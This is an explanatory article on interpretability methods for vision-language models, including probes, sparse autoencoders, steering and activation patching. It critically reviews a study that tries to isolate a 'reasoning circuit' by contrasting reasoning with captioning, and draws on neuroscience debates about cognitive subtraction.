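# Telling a reasoning circuit from captioning behaviour in vision-language models

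## Vision-language models, captioning and circuits

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. The same model can write a caption describing a photograph or answer a question about it, depending on what the user asks for. Some questions, such as what colour a bus is, need little beyond recognition. Others require the model to combine several judgments, for example to decide which half of a picture has more red circles when other shapes partly cover them.

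Some interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of such networks, want to know which parts of a VLM do this extra work. One approach is to record the model's activity while it answers hard questions and while it writes captions, then look at the difference. Whether that difference can be called a "reasoning circuit" depends on how a VLM processes an image and what a circuit is.

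### From image to answer

All three VLMs in *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) share an "adapter" design. A pretrained vision encoder turns patches of the image into a sequence of vectors. An adapter projects those vectors into the space where the language decoder represents words, and the decoder then processes them together with the text.

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) pairs a picture of an ostrich, edited to have three legs, with the question "How many legs does this animal have?" *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives the dimensions for one mid-sized open model, Google's Gemma-3-4B. The model would resize this picture to 896 by 896 pixels, cut it into a grid of 64 by 64 patches (4,096 in all), and pool these into 256 vectors, called image tokens. The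 image tokens enter the decoder's input sequence along with the question's tokens, and the same 34 decoder layers process both.

The decoder keeps a running vector at every position in the sequence, 2,560 numbers long in this model. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Their account concerns text-only models, but it also applies here because the decoder processes image tokens as additional positions. Each layer reads the stream and adds its output to it, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

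A layer adds to the stream through two kinds of component, attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between positions. For position *i*, a head computes a weight A(i,j) for each position *j* it can attend to, forms the weighted sum of the vectors it has read at those positions, and adds a projection of that sum to the stream at *i*. A head at the last token of the ostrich question could fetch information this way from the image tokens that cover the bird's legs. The MLP transforms each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final position's vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. In the simplest setting it outputs the token with the highest logit, which for the ostrich question might be "2" or "3". To generate a caption, the model repeats this procedure for each token.

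Text tokens can attend only to earlier positions, while Gemma-3 lets image tokens attend to one another in both directions. If the image comes before the question, the decoder's computations at the image tokens cannot depend on the question.

The newer Qwen3-VL models feed the image into the decoder at more than one point. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), they merge each 2-by-2 block of encoder features into one image token, and also add features from three intermediate depths of the encoder to the streams of the first three decoder layers. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) tested which entry point decides the answer by recolouring an object at one entry point only and asking for its colour. In Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B, recolouring at the input changed 65–74% of answers, and recolouring at the later entry points changed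 none. In an older model with the same general layout, recolouring changed 5% of answers at the input and 63% at the later entry points. A researcher who edits the image at one entry point therefore cannot assume that the edit has reached everything the model relies on. The attention layers have changed too. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) reports that the Qwen3.5 decoder has three layers of linear attention, a variant that needs less compute on long inputs, for every layer of full attention.

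### Reading a state and changing it

A network can carry information that has no effect on its answer. Some standard tools show only that the information is present, while others show that the model uses it.

A **probe** is a simple classifier trained to predict a label from a frozen model's internal state. Zhou and colleagues trained one per layer to read a count from the state at the last token of the prompt. Their models tended to give the familiar number regardless of what the picture showed. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered 138 of 197 ordinary images correctly, but only 6 of the edited counterparts. Yet in 49.8% of the cases where the 3B model gave the familiar count, the probe at some intermediate layer assigned the true count a probability above one half. For the 7B model the share was 62.5%. A successful probe shows only that the information is present in the model's state. In *All the Facts,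 Still the Wrong Answer* (2026), probes were better at identifying which items belonged to the correct solution than at predicting whether the VLM would answer correctly.

A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rewrite an internal state *h* as a few active features from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes strengths z = ReLU(W·h + b) and, in a common version, keeps only the *k* largest. Its decoder then rebuilds *h* as the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength. Nobody specifies the features in advance, so researchers name each one afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Yang and colleagues used a close relative of the SAE that approximates an MLP's output, and they needed 30 extra pictures of sea otters to become more certain what some features in a sea-otter example did. An active feature, like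 a successful probe, is evidence that information is present in the internal state.

**Steering** changes a feature's strength during a run. To move a feature with direction *d* from strength *z* to a chosen value *v*, the researcher adds (v − z)·d to the residual stream and watches the output. Yang and colleagues gave Gemma-3-4B a picture of Mars and the words "This is the planet", suppressed the features for Mars and switched on features they had found with a picture of Earth. The output moved to Earth-related concepts. Steering shows that a direction can influence the answer, but it is weaker evidence that the model relies on that direction in ordinary use, because a large enough push may change the output even along a direction that normally contributes little.

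**Ablation** removes a component's contribution, either by setting it to zero or by replacing it with an average over many inputs. If performance drops, the model was using something there. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) applies this to diagrams. It takes VLM states from which a probe could read a property, replaces them with the dataset average and measures the change in question answering. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains two weaknesses of ablation for text-only models. First, ablation can remove several pieces of information at once. One state may record that the sentence is English, that it concerns a landmark and that it asks for a place, and removing the state removes all of these. Second, ablation can miss a component's contribution, because some models have backup heads that take over when a head fails. In one case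 the backup made up for about 70% of the loss.

**Activation patching** is more selective. The researcher runs the model on one input, saves an internal state, and copies it into a run on a second input that differs in one chosen respect. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Both are English sentences about a location, so if a state copied from the Louvre run shifts the answer from "Rome" towards "Paris", it carries information about the landmark that the model uses. Copying a state from the intact run into a corrupted run tests whether that state is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying in the reverse direction tests whether the behaviour needs it. The results can differ, for example when a later component requires two inputs at once, because restoring either one alone has no effect even though both are necessary.

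Exact patching needs a separate run for each component, so in large models researchers often estimate the effect from gradients, using a method called attribution patching. Its reliability varies. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) compared it with exact patching in two robot-control models built on VLMs and found that the two methods agreed closely in only one model.

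Of these tools, patching gives the most direct evidence that a model uses information, but only for the difference between the two inputs and for the place the researcher patched. The ostrich experiment shows why the place matters. Working with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Zhou and colleagues copied the state at the last prompt token from the edited picture's run into the ordinary picture's run. They then measured how far the logit of the edited count rose relative to the familiar one. The effect was negligible at layers 4–10 but jumped from 0.067 to 0.223 at layer 27, with nearly all of the increase in the attention step. So in some middle layers, a probe can read the count at the last prompt token even though swapping the state there has little effect. This may be partly because the ordinary picture's image tokens stayed in place, so later heads could still fetch the old count from them.

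Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026), in *From Perception to Integration*, instead swapped the image tokens in four newer VLMs making simple judgments of colour, quantity, position and shape. The swaps shifted answers in the expected direction at early and middle layers, but less consistently at the last layer they tested, even though probes could still decode some labels late in the network. The models and tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but both results are consistent with visual information passing from the image tokens to the text positions, after which the copy at the image tokens has less effect on the answer.

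### What makes a set of components a circuit

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers have shown, by intervention, to produce a specified behaviour. It is always defined relative to a task. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, which covers text-only models, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) define a task as a distribution of prompts, a rule that fixes the correct answer to each, and a measure of success. They also require a statement of what replaces the rest of the network. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), also on text-only models, runs a circuit C on an input *x* by running the whole model on *x* while holding every component outside C at its mean over a dataset. If the score stays close to the full model's, researchers call the circuit faithful.

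In a counting task, Nikankin and colleagues gave VLMs pictures of objects and asked how many of one kind there were. The prompts followed a fixed template, and the answer was always a single word. The score was the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a wrong answer taken from another prompt. They ranked attention heads and individual MLP neurons by their estimated effect on this score and kept the smallest top-ranked set that preserved more than 80% of the model's performance.

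A circuit's definition depends on the input distribution as much as on the behaviour. When the same researchers replaced the pictures with equivalent text, across counting and four other tasks, the text and image circuits shared on average only 18% of their components. A description of a VLM's "counting circuit" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the model is counting from images or text. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) also describes how, in text-only models, two different circuits can both preserve performance on one task, so fixing the task does not guarantee a unique circuit.

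The word "circuit" is also used loosely. *SPARC* (Avogaro, Debnath and colleagues, 2026) calls two stages of a prompting pipeline the "perceptual circuit" and the "reasoning circuit". The first finds the relevant image regions, and the second uses them to answer.

A set of features does not meet the definition of a circuit just because it tells two datasets apart. For example, a feature that fires on question marks would separate questions from caption requests almost perfectly, but deleting it might not change any of the answers.

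*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) documents a real case of the same kind, in text-only models and with attention heads instead of features. The task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Xu picked out the heads that, at the end of the sentence, attended most selectively to the correct name. These look like the heads that should produce the answer. In the model Pythia 1B, which got 90.4% of the prompts right, ablating the top five raised accuracy by 7 points, not far from the average gain of 2.7 points for random heads in the same layers. Ablating a group of heads that merely attend to the previous token cut accuracy by 82 points. In another model, OLMoE, the same selection rule did find heads that mattered. Ablating them cut accuracy by 18 points, compared with half a point for random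 heads.

The Pythia heads did contribute, however. When Xu ablated them together with a second group of heads, which attends to the repeated name, accuracy fell to 37.6%, a larger drop than ablating the second group alone caused. Selectivity identified candidate heads, but only the interventions, including the joint ablation, showed what they contributed.

### Captioning as the thing to subtract

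When a VLM works out which half of a picture has more red circles, most of its activity would probably also occur if it were captioning the picture. Both tasks need the vision encoder, the recognition of shapes and colours, and the mechanisms for producing English. If the same image comes first in both prompts, the two runs have identical states at the image tokens and differ only once the text begins.

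This overlap makes subtraction attractive, because it is meant to remove the work that captioning and reasoning share and leave only the reasoning. For each feature or head, researchers subtract its average activity on captioning from its average activity on hard questions, then keep the components with the largest differences. *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, 2026) selects one of its feature sets by contrasting complex reasoning with plain captioning. The subtraction cancels only what the two sets of prompts have in common, so any other consistent difference between them remains along with the reasoning. A difference in average activity also does not establish that the model uses the component to reach its answer.

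## A study that set complex reasoning against plain captioning

In *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (March 2026), Zhou tested whether the SAE features behind visual reasoning in Qwen3-VL-8B, which has a 36-layer decoder, act as separate parts that researchers can adjust together. Zhou selected two sets of features, called Pattern and Global. According to Zhou, the Global set was based on a contrast between complex reasoning and captioning. Zhou changed the features' strengths while the model answered questions about synthetic pictures, and counted the answers that changed. Strengthening the Pattern set raised accuracy slightly, but editing both sets at once lowered it. Zhou concluded that such features do not combine in a modular way.

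### Scenes and questions

Zhou's generator produced 9,000 examples, split into 6,000 for training, 1,500 for validation and 1,500 for testing. Each picture is 128 by 128 pixels and divided into a 4-by-4 grid, with at most one object per cell. The objects come in 15 shapes, 12 colours and two sizes. For each scene, the generator picks one of seven task types and fills in a question template.

| Task type | What a typical question asks |
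|---|---|
| Counting | how many navy triangles there are |
| Comparison | whether yellow squares outnumber blue circles |
| Spatial | whether the red circle is left of the blue square |
| Existence | whether there is an orange triangle |
| Global | whether all the objects share one colour |
| Attribute logic | whether every triangle is either yellow or teal |
| Pattern | which colour completes a panel of tiles |

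Questions come in three levels of difficulty. Harder ones have more distracting objects, more conditions to check or, for the pattern type, a less obvious rule. The generator stores each scene's full contents, which let Zhou recompute all 9,000 answers with a separate program. There were no mismatches, so wrong answer labels are not a concern. It is debatable whether spotting an orange triangle is complex reasoning.

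Pattern examples differ from the rest in both their pictures and their questions. Each picture contains a 3-by-3 panel of coloured tiles with one cell masked, and the model has to name the missing colour.

### Choosing the layer

To decide where to intervene, Zhou trained a probe at every decoder layer to predict the task type from the layer's state, averaged over positions. Chance accuracy was 14.28%, and a probe trained on shuffled labels scored 14.31%. With the correct labels, accuracy was about 34% in layers 0–5, 59% in layers 6–11 and 85% in layers 12–17. It peaked at 99.37% in layer 21 and was still 96.5% in the last third of the decoder. Zhou interprets the peak as the stage where the model reasons about the picture, and calls it an implicit visual chain of thought.

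However, the probe was trained to identify the type of question, not its answer. It could correctly identify a counting question even if the model then miscounted, and the templates' wording alone could be enough to reveal the type. The probe also doesn't single out layer 21 very firmly, because layers 22–23 reached 98.8%. In a later discussion, Zhou places the circuit in layers 16–20, which excludes the layer used in the experiments.

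### Training the dictionary and selecting features

Zhou trained an SAE at layer 21 on activations from the synthetic training split. It has 32,768 features, with 32 active at a time, and Zhou mentions that they were learned from spatially pooled signals. If pooling left one vector per example, the SAE had 6,000 training vectors, fewer than one for every five features. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs of about the same size for the VLM LLaVA-Next on 1.5 billion tokens of captioned images. An SAE trained on a few thousand grid scenes may describe those scenes well but photographs poorly.

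Zhou then scored each feature by how well it separates two groups of examples. The score is Cohen's d, a standard measure of the distance between two averages:

d = (m₁ − m₀) / √((v₁ + v₀) / 2)

Here m₁ and v₁ are the mean and variance of the feature's strength on the target group, and m₀ and v₀ are the mean and variance on the comparison group. Suppose a feature averages 0.9 on pattern questions and 0.3 on all others, with a variance of 0.16 in both groups. The difference is 0.6 and the denominator is √0.16 = 0.4, so the score is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, which is the paper's threshold for calling a feature selective.

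A score of 1.5 is a large separation, but the two groups still overlap considerably. If the strengths followed a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen pattern example would outscore a randomly chosen other example about 86% of the time. The feature in the example also fires on other tasks, at a third of its usual strength. The score doesn't measure absolute size either. A feature with means of 0.06 and 0.03 and variances of 0.0004 also gets 1.5, although the difference in its strength is a twentieth as large.

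Zhou varied the threshold from 0.5 to 2.5. A threshold of 1.0 let in noisier features and unintentionally changed more answers, while thresholds of 2.0 and above reduced the intervention's success rate by about 15%. The threshold of 1.5 is a compromise between these two problems.

In the Pattern set, any feature that responds to the tile panel will fire on pattern examples and not on the rest, so it can score highly whether or not it helps the model find the missing colour. Zhou presents a heatmap of one Pattern feature, number 2398, which is active on the coloured tiles and inactive on the background. This heatmap is not evidence that the feature helps to complete the pattern, especially since the states at the image tokens cannot reflect the question, which comes after the image in Zhou's prompt.

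The heatmap's grid is also hard to reconcile with the model. Zhou resized the pictures to 336 by 336 pixels and reports a grid of 24 by 24 patches, or 576 cells. An encoder with 14-pixel patches would produce that grid, but Qwen3-VL uses 16-pixel patches and merges them in groups of four. *VTCBench* (2025) calculates the model's image token count as height times width divided by 1,024, which gives about 110 for a picture of this size.

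### What the Global set was compared with

The Pattern set is clearly defined as the result of comparing pattern questions with the other types. The Global set, by Zhou's description, should come from comparing complex reasoning with plain captioning, which requires captioning examples. In the appendix, Zhou says that the generator can optionally produce "non-reasoning controls", such as caption-like or single-attribute questions, but that "in this work we focus on the reasoning subset".

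Zhou may have generated caption-like controls only to select the Global features and left them out of the dataset's description. Alternatively, the Global set may have come from the same procedure as the Pattern set, with the "global" task type as the target group and the other six types as the comparison. The second explanation seems more likely because "Pattern" and "global" are both task types and the abstract describes both sets as "task-selective".

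On the first reading, the Global set would contain features that are more active when the model answers questions than when it describes a picture. On the second, it would contain features for questions about the whole image, such as whether there are more than three objects in total, as opposed to questions about particular objects. The second comparison is between two kinds of question and doesn't involve captioning.

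The appendix documents no captioning data. It gives no count of captioning examples, no captioning prompt and no explanation of how the examples were matched to the reasoning questions. Zhou may still have run the comparison, but until that is settled, the study cannot serve as evidence about how reasoning differs from captioning. Even if Zhou did run it, the controls may have been short questions with caption-like content, which differs from asking the model for a free description.

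### Scaling the features

Zhou's main test multiplies the strength of every feature in a set by a number *s* and leaves the others alone. If feature *i* has strength zᵢ and direction dᵢ, the new state is

h′ = h + (s − 1) · Σ zᵢdᵢ

with the sum running over the selected features. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, use the same rule in robot-control models and spell out its consequences. A scale of 0 deletes the features, a scale between 0 and 1 weakens them, a scale of 1 changes nothing, and anything above 1 strengthens them.

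Zhou ran the Pattern set at scale 2 and the union of Pattern and Global at scale 0.5. On the 1,500 test questions, the first edit raised accuracy by 0.37 percentage points (about six questions) and the second lowered it by 1.71 (about 26). A second set of figures, apparently for the same test, shows changes of +0.22 and −2.33 points from a starting accuracy of 70.6%.

The second set also includes the share of answers that changed, which helps in judging the size of the effects. At scale 2, the Pattern edit changed 10.44% of answers, or about 157, for a net gain of three. If each change had been equally likely to correct an answer or make it wrong, the net result would typically vary by about a dozen questions either way, so a gain of three is indistinguishable from no gain. The union edit changed about 217 answers for a net loss of 35, which is harder to attribute to chance.

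The two results are hard to compare because the edits change the Pattern features in opposite directions. By the formula, scale 2 doubles the Pattern features, while scale 0.5 halves both the Pattern and Global features. If strengthening the Pattern features helps the model, weakening them should hurt it. That would explain why one result is positive and the other negative, even without interference between the two sets.

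A test of whether two sets interfere requires them to be edited separately and together in the same way. Writing g for the model's performance, the interaction between Pattern and Global at a given scale is

g(both) − g(Pattern only) − g(Global only) + g(neither)

The interaction is zero if the effects are additive. Zhou's main comparison gives the first term, at scale 0.5, and the last term. But the Pattern result was measured at scale 2, so the interaction can't be computed from these numbers.

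Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, ran a test of this kind, though only on text prompts. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active SAE features, removed them in many combinations and measured the model's response each time. Using 256 of these combinations, they fitted a model that adds up the features' individual effects, then used it to rank another 128. Across three language models and six behaviours, the predicted ranking correlated with the true one at 0.978 on average. Adding a term for each pair of features raised the average correlation to 0.996.

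Interactions existed in every setting but were usually small. They mattered more when Ma and colleagues combined features to steer answers on the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro, where individual effects alone gave a correlation of 0.587 and including pairs raised it to 0.779. These results make it plausible that Zhou's two sets interact to some degree. They also suggest that interference is not usually strong, so a claim of strong interference in a VLM needs its own measurement.

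### Deleting the features

Zhou also set the features to zero. This changed the answer in 57.0% of test cases for the Pattern set and 77.0% for the union. The Pattern set makes up less than 0.5% of the dictionary, and Zhou adds that it is nearly below 0.03%, which would be about ten features. Zhou takes the result as proof that the reasoning depends on these features.

The effect is large for so few features, but it fits poorly with the idea that they serve pattern questions in particular. If the test split is roughly balanced, pattern questions make up only about 14% of it, so most of the 57% must come from other task types even if every pattern answer changed. Either the Pattern features also contribute substantially to those tasks, which a selectivity of 1.5 allows, or deleting them disrupts the model more generally.

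Under the formula, deletion subtracts the features' combined contribution from the state, and scale 2 adds the same contribution. The two edits are equal in size and opposite in sign, yet one changes 57% of answers and the other about 10%. A neural network need not respond symmetrically, but the gap is wide enough that it is worth checking whether both experiments applied the same kind of edit.

### A loss where there should be none

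Layer 10, where Zhou tried 15 scales between 0.2 and 2, shows the clearest sign of a mismatch between the formula and the experiment. Under the formula, the edit should leave the model unchanged at scale 1, but Zhou reports a loss of 16.0 points, with 33.1% of answers changed. Zhou also compares layers by a "steerability" score, which is the change in accuracy divided by the share of changed answers. Zhou measures both quantities at scale 1, where the formula would make them zero.

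One possible explanation is that the code replaces the model's state with the SAE's reconstruction of it. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) describes this as the standard way of steering with SAEs and notes that the reconstruction loses information. At scale 1 the features would be unchanged, but the model would still be running on an imperfect copy of its state.

Replacing a model's states with an SAE's imperfect reconstruction can severely damage performance. Jin and colleagues measured this in the robot-control model OpenVLA, which completed 68.0% of its tasks without the replacement. At layer 16, their SAE accounted for 99.9% of the variance in the model's states, but the robot completed no tasks when the reconstruction was used. In a second robot model, π0.5, success with reconstructions stayed above 95% at every layer they tried. Rajaram and colleagues found that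 the effect also depends on which tokens are reconstructed. In LLaVA-Next, reconstructing only the image tokens reduced accuracy on question-answering benchmarks only slightly, but reconstructing every token reduced it almost to chance. They suspected that their SAEs, trained mainly on captioning, did not suit the states that arise in multiple-choice questions.

Layer 10 could be especially vulnerable to reconstruction error. Zhou says that all interventions reuse the SAE trained at layer 21. If that includes the layer-10 experiment, the SAE was reconstructing states from a layer it was not trained on. A constant reconstruction error would also explain why accuracy barely changes between scales 0.55 and 1.25, where the loss stays between 15.7 and 17.2 points. It would not explain why the loss shrinks to 4.7 points at scale 2.

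Another possibility is that the code adds a vector of fixed length, multiplied by *s*, instead of rescaling the features in proportion to their activity. Zhou's discussion of limitations mentions clamping vectors "with constant magnitude", which sounds like this kind of edit. In that case scale 1 would change the activations, and the Pattern and union tests would change them in the same direction. But the smallest scales should then do the least harm, and at layer 10 they did the most, with a loss of 25.5 points at scale 0.2.

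Zhou's explanation is that weak edits add noise, which this layer amplifies, and that strong edits overcome it. This does not explain how an edit that changes nothing could add noise. The answer also matters for layer 21, because if the code substitutes a reconstruction there, the Pattern and union figures combine the effect of the features with the effect of the substitution, and the right baseline is a run at scale 1, not the unedited model. Zhou has promised to release the generator, its configuration files and the data splits, and refers to released code for the training settings. The intervention code would be enough to decide between these explanations.

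### Comparing the sets with random features

Zhou took several precautions that make the study more informative than a single before-and-after comparison. Zhou tested the models on questions separate from those used to train the SAE, and repeated the experiments on subsamples of different sizes and, according to the abstract, in several families of VLM. To check whether the union did more harm simply because it was a bigger edit, Zhou shrank its vector to the length of the Pattern vector, but the loss remained.

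The most useful check is a permutation control, in which Zhou shuffled the feature indices to edit random sets of the same size. If the effects are specific to the selected features, editing random sets should not reproduce them. The figures below are averages over five seeds, with standard deviations.

| Edit | Questions | Change in accuracy (points) | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern, scale 2 | 600 | +1.03 ± 0.7 | 10.97% |
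| Random set, scale 2 | 600 | −0.77 ± 1.0 | 15.41% |
| Union, scale 0.5 | 600 | −1.67 ± 0.6 | 14.73% |
| Random set, scale 0.5 | 600 | −0.67 ± 0.5 | 14.73% |
| Union, scale 0.5 | 1,000 | −0.62 ± 0.8 | 15.22% |

Zhou identifies the union's failure by two signs, a fall in accuracy and a high share of changed answers. The share of changed answers does not distinguish the union from random features, since both changed 14.73% of answers on 600 questions. The fall in accuracy is inconsistent. The union lost one point more than the random features on 600 questions, but on 1,000 questions it lost no more than the random features had on 600, and on 200 questions it lost only 0.1 points.

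The control results are more favourable for the Pattern set. The selected features raised accuracy, while random ones lowered it and changed more answers. The 1.8-point difference is small, about 11 questions in 600, but it is in the direction Zhou claims.

Random features change 15% of answers, which is odd because only 32 of the 32,768 features are active at any position. A small random set would usually contain none of the active ones, and rescaling inactive features does nothing. The published description fits two possible explanations. Every run could include a reconstruction error that changes some answers, or the shuffle could be limited to frequently active features, which would make the control stricter than it sounds.

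Zhou ran the permutation control on scaling but not on deletion. We therefore can't compare the 57% and 77% with how many answers change when equally active features are deleted at random.

In another control, Zhou added random vectors of the same length as the union's. These lowered accuracy on all task types. Zhou reports that the union's vectors made the model describe objects that were not there, while the random ones did not. The benchmark asks for an option letter, so its scores cannot measure such descriptions. Zhou presents the link to hallucination as a hypothesis and proposes a way to measure it in future work.

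### The proposed explanation

Zhou explains the union's failure geometrically. The Global features are active in nearly every case where the Pattern features are, but the two sets' average vectors have a cosine of −0.33, so they point partly in opposite directions. Among pairs with one feature from each set, 45% have a negative cosine. According to Zhou, the two contributions cancel, the useful signal shrinks towards zero, and the layer's normalisation step then amplifies the remaining noise.

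The numbers do not support such strong cancellation. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of −0.33 have a sum √(2 − 0.66) ≈ 1.16 times as long as either one. If their lengths differ, the sum can be shorter than the longer vector, but by no more than about 6%. The 45% figure is also unremarkable, because about half of all pairs of random directions have a negative cosine. In the appendix, Zhou reports a union vector roughly twice as long as a single set's vector, which contradicts a collapse and is the reason for the length-matching test.

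Even if the parts of the edit cancelled out completely, the model's own state would remain and its behaviour would stay close to normal. Cancellation would therefore not have the effect described.

### Transfer to other datasets

Zhou applied the same SAE and feature sets, unchanged, to 1,500 questions from each of four existing benchmarks. The task in NLVR2 is to judge whether a statement about two images is true, and in SNLI-VE it is to judge whether an image supports a sentence. VSR tests relations between image and text, and CLEVR has questions about computer-generated scenes of simple solids.

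| Dataset | Unedited accuracy | Pattern, scale 2 (points) | Answers changed | Union, scale 0.5 (points) | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | 89.5% | +2.54 | 4.83% | −6.29 | 6.72% |
| VSR | 82.8% | +1.37 | 11.50% | −4.53 | 14.17% |
| SNLI-VE | 40.7% | −0.33 | 5.35% | −3.18 | 11.31% |
| CLEVR | 53.2% | +1.53 | 21.50% | −2.68 | 22.36% |

The union lowered accuracy on all four tasks, and by more than on the synthetic test. Strengthening the Pattern set raised accuracy on three. The SNLI-VE result deserves little weight because Zhou reduced that task to two options and the unedited model scored below the 50% expected from guessing. The prompt or the label mapping may have been faulty before any feature was edited.

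The NLVR2 results are the study's best evidence that the Pattern features have a real effect. Each question has two options, so every changed answer goes from wrong to right or from right to wrong, and both counts can be calculated from the table. The edit corrected about 55 answers and made about 17 wrong, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Editing features chosen for a puzzle about coloured tiles therefore corrected about a third of the model's errors on statements about pairs of images.

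That could mean that the features contribute to some general reasoning ability, or that they shift the model's preference between the letters A and B. If a model favours one letter too much, an edit that pushes it towards the other raises accuracy, and an edit that pushes it further the same way lowers accuracy. The union edit, which by the formula weakens the Pattern features, made about 98 correct answers on NLVR2 wrong and corrected about three wrong ones. Repeating the edit with the options in reverse order would distinguish the two explanations, because a shift in letter preference would then raise accuracy where it had lowered it.

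## How the contrasting datasets are built

Contrasting reasoning with captioning requires a set of inputs for each, and Zhou documented only the reasoning set. Other researchers have published data that could supply both sets, though most of them did so to train or test models rather than to study their internals. Isolating reasoning with such data depends on an assumption that neuroscientists have debated for decades.

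### What subtraction assumes

Alexander, Trengove and van Leeuwen (2015), in *Donders is dead*, trace the method to Franciscus Donders (1818–1889). He measured how much longer people take to react to a signal when they also have to choose a response, and took the extra time as the duration of the choice. Brain-imaging researchers apply the same logic to brain activity. According to the primer *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, the two tasks should have similar inputs and similar outputs, such as a button press, and differ only in the processing between them. A comparison in which a VLM writes a paragraph in one condition and a single letter in the other does not have similar outputs.

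Neuroscientists call the underlying assumption pure insertion. *Mind the gap*, which discusses creativity research, describes it as the idea that the condition of interest differs from the control by one inserted operation. Under this assumption, a VLM answering a hard question would do exactly what it does when captioning, plus reasoning.

Friston, Price and colleagues (1996), in *The trouble with cognitive subtraction*, argue that the brain does not work this way, because adding one process can change how another runs. Suppose a component has baseline activity b. Perceiving the image adds p, reasoning adds r, and doing both at once adds a further amount i, the interaction. Then:

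- captioning: b + p
- reasoning: b + p + r + i
- difference: r + i

Pure insertion requires i to be zero. If it isn't, a component can show a large difference even when r is zero.

Friston and colleagues found a case like this by varying object recognition and name retrieval independently. Recognising an object activated the inferotemporal cortex, a region in the lower part of the temporal lobe. Retrieving the object's name strongly changed that activation but did not activate the region by itself. If they had only subtracted the activity during viewing from the activity during naming, the region would have looked like a naming area.

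The same could happen in a VLM. An attention head that fetches the positions of circles might have an average activity of 0.3 during captioning and 0.8 when the model compares two halves of a picture. Subtraction gives it a score of 0.5 and might put it near the top of a list of reasoning components, even though it does the same job in both tasks. The model may need this head to answer, but including it means the list mixes perception with reasoning. Friston (1998), in *Imaging neuroscience*, makes a similar point with a hypothetical brain area that responds more to words than to strings of made-up letters. If the area responds to any string of letters, and more strongly when the reader also retrieves a sound, calling it a "word-form area" would be misleading.

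*Subtractions, conjunctions and interactions in experimental design of activation studies* also raises the practical difficulty of finding a baseline task that engages everything except the process of interest. Captioning is a doubtful candidate because a model can describe a picture full of circles without counting them.

Some papers still defend subtraction for certain tasks. *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory?*, a study of a patient with a selective memory deficit, concludes that subtraction works for short-term memory of speech sounds, but leaves open whether it works for semantic and executive functions. *Mind the gap* accepts it for perceptual and well-controlled tasks but not for creative thinking, where two ways of solving a problem usually differ in several operations. Complex reasoning and captioning also differ in several operations.

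Evidence from neural networks is mixed. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 11 text-only models and 5 VLMs. One contrast compared ten stories about a person's false belief with ten about a photograph with false information, and another compared hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. Deleting the 1% of units that ranked highest did not hurt performance significantly more than deleting random units or the lowest-ranked ones. On three benchmarks about other people's beliefs, deleting the units from the arithmetic contrast did more damage than deleting those from the belief contrast.

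Ten stories are not many, however. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) studied text-only models using 100 new items for each condition. In two of their four sets, they gave every target item its own matched control. They report causal evidence for units that support reasoning about other minds, where earlier work with far fewer items had found little. They also warn that superficial differences between target and control items may affect a language model more than a person. Jamaa and colleagues' negative results may therefore partly reflect how they built their contrasts.

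### Two separate corpora

The simplest way to build a captioning contrast is to take descriptions from one collection and reasoning questions from another. An early source of both is LLaVA-Instruct, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced to train the VLM LLaVA. GPT-4 wrote the data about photographs from the public COCO collection, using each photograph's captions and the coordinates of boxes around its objects, without the image itself. It produced about 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 items labelled "complex reasoning".

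One photograph shows people loading luggage into a black SUV in an underground car park. The conversation about it includes a question about the type of vehicle, and the detailed description says where the people and bags are. The complex-reasoning question is "What challenges do these people face?" The answer first describes the people, the car and the luggage, then explains that they have to fit everything into the car. One of the captions that GPT-4 received was "People try to fit all of their luggage in an SUV," so a model that could write this caption would already have most of the answer.

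This item is labelled complex reasoning because that is what Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write. They wrote a few examples of each type by hand to guide GPT-4, and these were the only human annotations they made during data collection. The label records what they requested, which may differ from what a VLM has to do to answer. Anything else the request influenced, such as the answer's length or opening phrases, is also correlated with the label.

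The categories also overlap. The prompt for conversations includes a request for "complex questions", such as ones about background knowledge. One guiding example for conversations concerns a fire hydrant in deep snow, and its last question is what the image suggests about the city's winter. The several-paragraph answer covers emergency access, transport and business. This exchange would fit the complex-reasoning category at least as well as the SUV question does. The instructions for detailed descriptions also include "Offer a thorough analysis of the image".

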